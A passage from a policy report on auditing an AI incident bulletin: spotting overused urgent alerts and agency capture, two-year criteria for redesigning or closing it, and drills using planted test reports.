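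Recipients can keep up with only so many urgent requests. In June 2026 CISA replaced its flat deadlines for federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities with deadlines based on risk. The security firm Tenable reports that in CISA's first analysis at one large agency, only 1% of vulnerability instances needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If a third of the bulletin's notices are urgent alerts, its operator is almost certainly overusing the label.

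Capture by an agency is harder to spot because each decision may look reasonable. Suppose 60% of reports concern harm to consumers, but only 10% of notices do and 80% concern hacking. The gap may exist only because hacking has clearer remedies. The auditor should read a random sample of the rejected consumer reports and decide how many passed the bulletin's inclusion test. The auditor should also check delays this way, particularly for notices about AI systems that the funding agencies use.

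### When to redesign or close it

Before the bulletin opens, its funders should write down the conditions for closing or redesigning it. Once it is running, its staff will have jobs to protect, and its supporters will be able to argue that a busy year shows it is needed or that a quiet one shows it is succeeding. The fourth-year sunset review comes too late to correct a bulletin that never worked, so the auditor should apply a simpler test after two years.

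| Result after two years | Decision |
|---|---|
| The operator first learned of more than half of serious public incidents from the press | Redesign intake, with a new host or stronger legal protection |
| Reports arrive, but fewer than 30% of sampled recipients act on urgent alerts | Redesign delivery, perhaps by sending alerts through ISACs |
| Most recipients already knew what was in at least nine out of ten urgent alerts | Close it and pass the records to the services that told them |
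| A redesign has not met its target within another year | Close it |

These thresholds are reliable only with enough cases. If the press was first to report 26 of 40 serious incidents, its share is 65%, with an uncertainty range of about 50% to 80%, which is just enough to act on. Five of eight is nearly the same share, but eight incidents are far too few to justify changing the host.

A bulletin that has had little to do may still be worth keeping, because its greatest value may be in one warning about a rare and terrible event. Two ordinary years can't show whether it would deliver that warning, but the operator can test this with drills. Twice a year, a volunteer laboratory could send in a realistic false report that the auditor knows about and the analysts don't. The auditor could time how long the analysts take to produce a draft, and stop it before release. If the bulletin passes its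 drills and journalists have also found few incidents, a low number of reports is a reason to make it smaller and cheaper, but not to close it.
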